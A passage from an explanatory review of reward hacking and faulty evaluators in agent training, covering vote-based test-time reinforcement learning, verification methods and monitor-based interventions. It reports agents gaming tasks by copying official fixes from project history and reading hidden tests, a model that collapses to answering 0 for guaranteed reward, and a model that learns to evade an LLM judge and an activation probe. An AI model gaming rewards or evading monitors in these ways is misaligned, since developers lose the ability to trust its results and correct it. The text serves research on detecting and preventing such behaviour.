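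An agent looking for a way around the task can also respond to a repair by finding another exploit. Luo, Luu and colleagues studied this with agents that fix bugs in real software. The most common exploit was to search the project's recorded history for the official fix and copy it. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the share with a confirmed hack rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. It was 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, on slightly different sets of tasks. The researchers don't attribute the drop to better-behaved models, since access to the history and the internet may have differed between runs.

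They then repaired three tasks. In one, they removed the official fix from the project's history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different websites. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off internet access. Afterward, Fable 5 solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other two models never did.

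Replaying an old exploit shows only that this particular exploit no longer works. The researchers therefore also ran new agents on each repaired task to see whether the agents found another exploit and whether the task could still be solved honestly.

Telling an agent what the user wants should help more if the agent has misunderstood than if it already knows. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti described earlier, one sentence that gave the specification priority removed every violation. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a table, apparently from METR's 2025 tests, in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended.

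Asking agents to look for their own hacks has also had mixed results. In the 100-step study, some agents reviewed their history for signs of reward hacking whenever their visible score improved. This lowered the hacking rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the algorithm tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews at random steps helped on the kernel tasks when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one, but not when the chance was 10% or 20%. There's no obvious reason why 15% would work better than either, so part of that improvement may be noise.

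## When a wrong evaluator is used for training

A Reflexion agent stores everything it learns from a faulty test in its notes, so deleting the notes erases what it learned. Training instead uses the evaluator's verdicts to change the model's weights. If developers trained the median agent on verdicts from its faulty test, the model would become more likely to return the lower middle number for every user, even in conversations unrelated to the test. The changed model's next attempts would then be evaluated by the same test.

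Unlike a faulty test, which stays the same during training, a vote among the model's own answers changes with each update to the model. If the vote picks a wrong answer, training on it can make the model give that answer more often, which increases its share of later votes.

### Training on the majority vote

A vote needs no answer key, so developers can train on questions that nobody has answered for them. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning. In the version studied by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, each round goes like this:

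1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which the training treats as correct.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update to the weights, based on 32 of the answers, makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the questions again, and a new vote sets the next pseudo-labels.

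Suppose 40 of the 64 answers to a question are "12" and the other 24 are "15". If 12 is right, the update makes the model more reliable. If 15 is right, the update penalizes the right answers, and 12 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

The size of the majority has a surprising effect. The update compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. As Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out, if a fraction f of the answers match the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets a push proportional to

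√((1 − f)/f).

The push toward each matching answer is 3 when only 10% of the answers match the pseudo-label and 1/3 when 90% do, so the total push is 0.3 in both cases (0.1 × 3 and 0.9 × 1/3). Training therefore reinforces a pseudo-label backed by 10% of the answers as much as one backed by 90%, even though the first is less likely to be right. When every answer matches, the push is zero, so training on that question neither reinforces a unanimous mistake further nor corrects it.

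The method often works well despite this. In Yan and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 46.5% to 85.7%. But some of the published gains are less impressive than they look. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024 with answers limited to 2,560 tokens. When Yan and colleagues gave the same model 10,240 tokens and turned on its reasoning mode, it scored 38.9% on AIME 2025 before any vote-based training. Much of the 36.4-point gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within the 2,560-token limit.

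### Two ways for the vote to be wrong

In November 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divided the errors in these labels into two kinds:

- With a *wrong majority*, the answer that the model gives most often is wrong. Any number of samples would lead to the same mistake.
- With *sampling noise*, the most common answer in the sample isn't the one that the model gives most often overall. A larger sample makes this less likely.

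For a question with only two possible answers, the two kinds combine exactly. Let B be 1 if the model's overall majority answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the sampled vote differs from that overall majority. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

If the overall majority is right, U equals V, so reducing the noise reduces the error. If it is wrong, U equals 1 − V. The vote can then pick the right answer only by chance, and taking more samples makes that less likely.

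Wang and colleagues also give a limit on the noise. If the model is right with probability ρ on each of m independent samples, then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. With 101 samples, the exponent is −2 × 101 × 0.01 = −2.02, so V is at most 13.3% and the vote is wrong at least 86.7% of the time. With 401 samples, the exponent is −8.02 and the vote is wrong at least 99.97% of the time. These are guaranteed minimums. The exact chances, from the binomial distribution, are higher:

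| Samples | Model right 40% of the time: minimum chance of a wrong vote | Model right 40% of the time: exact chance | Model right 60% of the time: exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 19.7% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 86.7% | 98% | 2% |
| 401 | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

A model that is right 40% of the time would produce correct labels for 40% of questions if training used one sample per question, but almost none if training used a vote over 401 samples per question.

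Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win if the wrong votes are split among several answers. The two-answer case applies when most of the model's wrong votes go to the same answer.

Nothing in the votes shows whether a large majority is right. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their training method to limit only the damage from sampling noise, mainly by making more cautious updates when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but that count appears to include two ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed.

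### Agreement without accuracy

In one of those collapses, nearly all the labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The share of answers agreeing with the vote rose to nearly 100%, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near zero. Accuracy eventually fell from 0.8% to zero. That drop was small, but anyone who judged the model's reliability by its agreement with itself would have become more confident as training went on.

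The same model started with a much higher accuracy, 39.5%, on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Ordinary vote-based training lowered this to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues' more cautious method raised it to 45.3%, so a wrong majority can't have been the only cause of the drop.

A model can also reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Its performance improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 whatever the question.

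In one example, the model had to find how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because every other attempt at the same question also ended in 0.

This is reward hacking in the formal sense from the first section, since the vote gives a model that always answers 0 a higher score than one that is right 80% of the time. Training favored a habit that guarantees agreement. The model could still work out these two problems, but its answers no longer followed from its reasoning, so a user who read only the final answer would not benefit from that reasoning.

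Agreement should rise in any successful training run, because right answers agree with one another. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems twice, once with votes as labels and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes, and when it neared its maximum at about step 125, accuracy levelled off too. Final accuracy was 22% with votes and 63% with the true answers, but 63% isn't a fair target because that model had trained on the answers to its own test.

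### When wrong labels do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training often doesn't fail even when most of the labels are wrong, contrary to what these cases suggest. Their explanation is that an update combines many questions, so the effects of wrong labels can cancel.

They compared *gradients*, which give the direction in which an update moves the weights. For each answer the model gave, they stored a compressed record of the weight changes that would make that answer more likely. They could then use the same set of answers to calculate what the update would have been with true answers, votes or random rewards. They compared updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

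Even two updates that both use true answers don't line up perfectly if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and found cosines of 0.37 to 0.84 between two such updates, depending on the model. When they used votes for one half and true answers for the other, the cosines were almost the same, at 0.36 to 0.83. They then corrected for the noise that comes from using a limited number of questions:

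corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z).

Here X compares votes with true answers, Y compares true answers with true answers, and Z compares votes with votes. The result was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. Values above 1 are due to estimation error. On average, votes therefore moved the weights in the same direction as true answers.

At the start of training, the majority-vote labels from the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, were right on only 34% of the questions. The main comparison left out questions where the model never gave a right answer, because training on true answers provides no gradient there. Including them barely changed the corrected cosine, which was then 0.985, but the stray part of the vote-based update grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the true-answer update.

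### Why the errors cancel

In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions' gradients, because the model uses the same weights for every question. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimated that the vote-based update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

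Suppose each question pushes the weights one unit in a useful direction that all the questions share, and adds an error of five units in a random direction. With 25 questions, the useful pushes add up to 25 units. The random errors partly cancel and typically come to 5 × √25, which is also 25 units. With 2,500 questions, the useful pushes add up to 2,500 units and the errors to only about 250. If all the errors pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 12,500 units, and a larger batch wouldn't help.

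To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with the true rewards for one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and made some of them wrong, either at random or by a rule that punished the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-answer update.

| Share of rewards made wrong | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
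| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were wrong, random errors did not change the direction of the update, but the length rule made the update point slightly away from the right direction. A developer therefore can't tell much from an evaluator's error rate alone about the harm it will do in training, and also needs to know whether its errors favor the same kind of answer on every question.

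Training on votes can sometimes correct a wrong majority answer. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of vote-based training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, a majority vote over 64 samples was correct on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems for the model trained on true answers and 77.2% for the one trained on votes, up from 74.7% before training. The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with votes. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try.

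Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close it. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. The training runs covered only one model and lasted 26 steps, and the model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15.

### When errors add up

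Wilson and colleagues' results conflict with the collapses less than they seem to, because the training runs were very different. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a pool of 29,000, so in 26 steps the model would have seen less than a quarter of the pool. Wang and colleagues' AIME run went through the same 30 problems 240 times, in batches of 24. A label error that is harmless once may do damage when the model trains on it hundreds of times. Wilson and colleagues also estimated that the shared signal starts to dominate at about 37 to 50 questions per batch. That estimate comes from a different model, but it suggests that 24 questions may be too few for the errors to cancel.

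The model that always answered 0 had a larger pool (1,024 questions), but at 64 questions per step it had gone through the pool about 30 times by step 500. Answering 0 is also an error that doesn't cancel across questions, because it pushes the weights in a similar direction each time. The model's early improvement and later collapse would make sense if its errors were unrelated at first and became shared as it answered 0 more often. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure gradients during a collapse, so this explanation is untested.

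It also leaves some results unexplained. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's corrected cosine of 0.997 before training indicated a good first update, but Rahman and colleagues found that its performance got worse when they trained it on votes. Of the models they tested, only the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains.

Rahman and colleagues traced the difference to how the models reason. They replaced some of the correct training labels with each model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while the Llama model got worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, and its reasoning often didn't support its answers. It seemed to be memorizing the labels. After the researchers trained a base version of Llama on extra mathematics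 text and then on worked solutions, it could also improve through vote-based training.

All of these experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model's majority answer should be wrong less often on the same questions, but the earlier findings on shared errors suggest a vote may be less likely to expose its remaining mistakes.

### Checking the votes with a tool

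A wrong majority can lose the vote if outside evidence counts against it. Liao and colleagues had a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's result matched the solution's answer, that answer counted as five votes instead of one.

Suppose ten of 16 solutions give the same wrong answer and six give the right one. If two of the wrong solutions and four of the right ones pass the check, the wrong answer gets 2 × 5 + 8 = 18 votes and the right answer gets 4 × 5 + 2 = 22. The right answer becomes the pseudo-label even though most solutions were wrong.

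On AIME 2024, tool-checked votes raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8%. Five points is only one or two problems out of 30, but tool-checked votes also did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were usually smaller, such as from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. With 16 samples per question, the method beat plain voting with 64 and used 60% fewer tokens, including those for the checker.

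The difference was much larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of them before training and 48.6% after training on plain votes. When an automated logic solver checked the solutions, the model reached 78.5%.

The mathematics checker was poor by comparison. It judged about three-quarters of solutions correctly, and fewer than 40% of the solutions it passed were right. It still helped because a solution that passed was more likely to be right than an unchecked one, which is enough to tip a close vote. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than ignoring every solution that failed. With a very weak checker of half a billion parameters, the labels became less stable than those from plain voting.

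In this case, a separate checker that was worse at mathematics but specialized in code also helped more than self-checking. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own solutions, accuracy rose only to 16.7%. Neither check would reliably catch a correct calculation of the wrong thing, and neither would recalculating the sums in the first section.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

Yan and colleagues instead withhold the pseudo-label when the vote is unclear. The top answer must have at least 37.5% of the votes and lead the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 samples, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five.

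The model still learns something from the other questions. An answer counts as probably wrong if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was more uncertain than average while writing it. The update makes that answer less likely without treating any answer as correct.

With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B reached 8.4% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 2.6% for plain voting, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9%, compared with 16.8%. Abstaining helped only when the model could also learn from the penalties for unlikely answers. Without those penalties, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2%, below its score of 1.9% before training. Without the stricter voting rule, it scored 3.9%.

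The stricter rule can also abstain too often. On Minerva, a set of science problems with a lot of physics, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with it and 31.6% with plain voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had too little physics knowledge for its answers to agree, and that it often wrote the same right answer in different forms, which split the vote. Yet on the same problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 41.6% with the stricter rule, while with plain voting it peaked at 14.5% and then got worse.

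Abstaining does not protect against a clear majority for a wrong answer. In the two-answer example, the wrong answer gets about 60% of the votes and leads by 20 points, so it passes both tests. The model that always answered 0 would also pass both, with 100% of the votes.

### Detecting when right answers disappear

Lin and colleagues tried to detect a wrong majority while it was forming. They tracked individual problems through training and found that a right answer often competed for the majority early on, then almost vanished. On the MATH-500 problems that ended badly for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, right answers won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Some of that decline is inevitable because the researchers selected problems that ended badly, but they also report that such problems rarely recovered.

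Overall accuracy can hide these losses. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as "degraded" for this model and only 0.2% as newly learned, even though its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They describe degraded problems as having gone from correct to incorrect, but that can't be true of all of them, because accuracy would then be at most 46.2%. The category presumably includes problems that the model still solves, but less often.

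Their warning sign is the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps in which the winning answer changed. It can be measured without an answer key. A high rate means that the model is still switching between answers, and a falling rate means that it is settling on one, which may be right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues use it to change the training in three ways:

- While the winner keeps changing, they reduce the reward for matching it.
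- During the same period, they give a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so that a right minority has a chance to survive.
- Once a contested question has settled on one answer, they randomly skip some of its updates, in case the answer is wrong.

On AIME 2025, this method raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for plain voting, a difference of between two and three problems out of 30. Qwen's average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 45.5%. For Llama, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, though another method had a slightly higher average accuracy.

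The approach works best on questions that the model gets right about 30% to 70% of the time before training. If a model gives the same wrong answer from the start, the winning answer never changes and there is no correct minority answer to protect. Lin and colleagues slightly reduce the reward on questions that have never had a competing answer, but this also slows learning on questions that the model has always answered correctly.

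## Which changes to the evaluator help

Several repairs described so far give the agent better information, such as specific failure feedback, skeptical prompts and tool-checked votes. Others change how the evaluator looks for errors, limit how often it makes mistakes, or change what happens after its verdict. Most address only one defect, so a developer needs to know which mistakes an evaluator makes before choosing a repair.

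### Looking for evidence against an action

A wrong action can pass every check meant to confirm it, so *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should look for evidence against an action before taking it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest canceled.

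Their method, BlackSwan, applies whenever the agent is about to change something, such as by sending a payment request:

1. The agent states what the action should accomplish.
2. Before gathering new evidence, it lists specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each one to a part of the code it is about to run.
3. It investigates each suspicion using only actions that read information, and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.
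4. If it confirms any suspicion, it withholds the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead, even if some suspicions remain unresolved.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. With Qwen3.5-27B in its reasoning mode, the agent completed 84.7% of the 417 harder tasks, compared with 58.4% without checks. The best competing method, ACCORD, which looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold, reached 69.8%.

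They then varied two parts of the method separately, with the reasoning mode off. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| | Agent lists its questions before testing | Agent forms its questions while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Asks what must hold for the action to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the agent had to list its questions before answering any of them. Oh and colleagues think that a model that writes and answers its questions together tends to raise doubts it is likely to dismiss. Listing the questions first added 3.4 points even when the agent was looking for evidence that the action was right, but results for the full method varied by about that much between runs.

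The agent also needs a way to test its suspicions. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-5.2-Codex looked for bugs without being able to run the code, it became more cautious but no better at spotting failures.

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. But in about four out of five failed tasks, BlackSwan had approved the final action. It also has trouble with required steps that the agent never proposes, because there is no action to check. Ambiguous requests are a problem too, because BlackSwan keeps raising the same suspicion when nothing in the environment can settle it.

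The extra checking can be expensive. For three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The gain was smaller for GLM-5.3-Flash, which completed 77.5% of the harder tasks without checks and 83.5% with them.

### Training an agent on repairs of its own attempts

A developer can also train an agent to check its work better. The obvious way is to train it to imitate a stronger model solving many tasks, but this teaches the agent to check the stronger model's solutions, which probably contain different mistakes from the agent's own.

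Luo and colleagues therefore let the weaker agent work until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any errors and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, about 7,500 for each agent, and trained that agent to imitate only the stronger model's part.

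| Agent and benchmark | Before this training | Trained on full demonstrations | Trained on repairs of its own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
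| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench, the gains were between 9.7 and 16.9 points. The training tasks were all command-line tasks, so SWE-bench tests whether the training damaged other skills. Full demonstrations did considerable damage, while the new method did little or none.

Better checking and repair account for only part of the improvement. The average gain on TerminalBench was 12.7 points, of which 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agent did afterward.

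Those 7.2 points may also come more from repair than from detection. In Luo and colleagues' earlier diagnosis, GLM-5.2 caught only 54% of its own wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. But GLM-5.2 fixed 76% of the errors it caught, and Qwen3.5-9B fixed only 24%. GLM-5.2, the stronger model, may have made mistakes that were harder to spot, but it was clearly the better model to learn repair from.

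The trained agents wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but took fewer turns, so the total number of tokens they read and wrote fell by amounts ranging from slight to 22%. The method requires more during training, when it needs a stronger model and thousands of tasks with a reliable grader.

### Limiting how often a score raises a false alarm

Many evaluators score every step instead of giving a single verdict. To stop failing runs early, a developer has to choose a minimum score, and a cutoff that looks reasonable may stop many runs that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to choose a cutoff with a known limit on these false alarms.

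The method compares how common a sequence of scores is among failed and successful runs:

M = probability of these scores in a failed run / probability of these scores in a successful run.

If a run's scores so far are six times as common among failed runs, M is 6. The method recalculates M after each step and flags the run as soon as M passes a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developer needs past runs already marked as successes or failures. Some of them are used to estimate M. For the others, the method records the highest value that M reached in each successful run, then sets a threshold that few of those values exceed. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold will flag no more than a share α of successful runs. The number of successful runs needed for the threshold is at least

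log δ / log(1 − α).

Sadhuka and colleagues split an overall limit of 10% into α = 9% and δ = 1%, which requires at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the method never flags anything. In their experiments, a few hundred past runs were enough for good results.

A limit on false alarms promises nothing about how many failed runs the method will catch. A rule that never flags a run has no false alarms at all. On HotpotQA, with the limit set at 40%, three methods gave these results:

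| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with a simple cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a guaranteed threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Both methods with a guarantee stayed within the limit, but E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures. Users still can't tell from the limit how far to trust an unflagged run. If only 30% of runs succeed, E-valuator's rates on HotpotQA would leave 21 successful and 15 failed runs unflagged out of every 100, so only 57% of unflagged runs would be right.

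Stopping runs early can also lower accuracy. On the MATH problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling past ones. If an agent revises its work to raise the score, high scores may become common among failed runs too, and the old threshold may miss them. A developer who cares more about missed failures can limit those instead by reversing the roles of success and failure. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) limits both kinds of error while choosing among evaluators with different costs.

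### Writing a check for a task that has none

For many tasks there is no evaluator to improve. *Veritas* has a coding agent write one from the task description and the starting state of the environment. The agent sees no reference solution and none of the attempts that its program will judge. It gets three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the finished evaluator will receive. If a conversation and a database disagree, the database decides, because an agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it.
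- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and banking, which a task may assume without stating.
- Nine principles for writing checks. For example, the evaluator should judge results instead of methods, and each check should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

The researchers compared the verdicts of these evaluators with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

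κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, then 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one. All the agents in this comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Same coding agent without the help | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
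| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

In one scientific task, a program had to locate damage in a plate. The ordinary agent's evaluator checked only that the program ran and returned output in the right form, so it accepted a placeholder that always answered "the center". The Veritas evaluator placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

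Veritas led on all four benchmarks with GLM-5.2, but most settings were run only once and some margins were small. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

The main remaining error is rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas evaluators accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. These evaluators are programs, so like the median test, they will normally reject the same solution every time. An agent in a loop would then have to find another correct solution that passes or change its answer to a wrong one that does.

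Nobody has tested these evaluators in such a loop. Most of the attempts they judged were artificial, such as a reference solution, an empty run, or a correct result with one file corrupted. A revising agent's errors will probably be subtler, so a kappa measured on artificial attempts may overstate how well the evaluator would work in the loop.

### Do extra critics add independent evidence?

In one programming task, a Reflexion agent had to sum the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, it decided that the function should "double the difference" between elements, apparently because the function was named `double_the_difference`.

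*MAR* (Ozer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports this case from a rerun of Reflexion. Its alternative, Multi-Agent Reflexion, replaces the single reflection model with several critics that have different instructions, such as questioning every assumption or looking for unusual cases. The critics diagnose the failure and debate it for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their conclusions into one reflection.

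| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No reflection | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 hard questions | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain on HotpotQA is only three questions. The HumanEval gain is larger, but the multi-agent version apparently had three attempts per problem while Reflexion had two, which could explain part of it. The debates roughly tripled the number of calls to the model.

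Adding critics also can't correct a wrong verdict that all of them accept. HotpotQA's evaluator required an exact match with the answer key, so it rejected "Stone Brewing Co" when the key had "Stone Brewing". The critics then had to explain an error the agent hadn't made, and by the fifth trial the agent was still searching and ran out of time.

Every critic that Ozer and colleagues used was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the critics probably shared most of their factual errors, though the study didn't measure how often they were wrong together. Even different models can share errors. When Kohli tested nine of them as judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. Giving critics different instructions can still help an agent that is stuck on one idea, because the critics propose different explanations.

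Another option is to treat agreement among judges as a reason to check further. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges is likely to share a factual error and sends risky approvals to a check that uses outside evidence.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried to make the evaluator more accurate. A small Qwen model answered each mathematics problem eight times, and a program marked the answers using the answer key. The researchers then trained the model to predict those marks, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and never rewarded it for solving a problem.

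| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

This table shows how accurately each model judged another model's solutions. Training to judge helped the smallest model most. Training to solve problems helped the largest model almost as much as training to judge did.

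Training to judge also improved the models' problem solving about as much as training to solve did. After training to judge, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training to solve, and its answers were about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two gave that model its best average, 40.3%.

The answer key adds independent evidence only during training. Afterward, the same model still solves the problems and judges the answers. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem that the model got wrong in all eight attempts, because the model had little to learn from them. Those problems include the consistent mistakes that a self-checking agent is most likely to miss, so this training may mainly help with occasional errors.

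The results from voting fit that explanation. Adding the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on the science problems in Minerva. On AIME 2025 it raised the score by one problem out of 30. These gains are evidence that the verdicts carry some information beyond the vote, but are much smaller than one might expect from the 16.7-point rise in judging accuracy. All the experiments used small models and mathematical problems.

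### Using a monitor during training

A developer who suspects that a training reward has a loophole can add a monitor that flags attempts to exploit it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) compared penalizing a flagged attempt with dropping it so that the model learns nothing from it.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the grading. One monitor was a language-model judge that read the program, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With a simple penalty, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

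The model learned to evade both monitors. It presented its exploits in ways that made the judge less likely to flag them. In the runs with the probe, it first found exploits that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed so that the probe missed more.

Switching to a different judge after training wouldn't fully reveal the problem. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training.

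The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, even when the simulated monitors were right only 70% of the time. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes because they have no pattern. Random errors also did less damage than patterned ones in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

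Light or infrequent penalties for flagged attempts didn't stop the hacking. Heavier penalties suppressed it better but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor, and in 40% of runs with the strongest penalty, the model ended up giving almost no correct answers. Dropping flagged attempts instead of penalizing them prevented the change in internal activity, but the model could still use exploits that the probe had always missed. When the judge flagged the attempts, dropping them had no advantage over penalizing them.

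Easier problems helped with or without a monitor. Without one, every run on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. A model that can often earn the reward by solving the problem has less to gain from the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and more sensitive monitors with either a stronger judge or a probe, and dropped the attempts the probe flagged. On medical questions where the reward favored agreeing with the patient, the judge and the probe each lowered the hacking rate to that of a model trained without the loophole. On a task that rewarded detailed biographies even when the details were false, the judge lowered the rate by 86 points and the probe by only 9. These results come from one small model, and none of the methods eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

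### Revise, check again or stop

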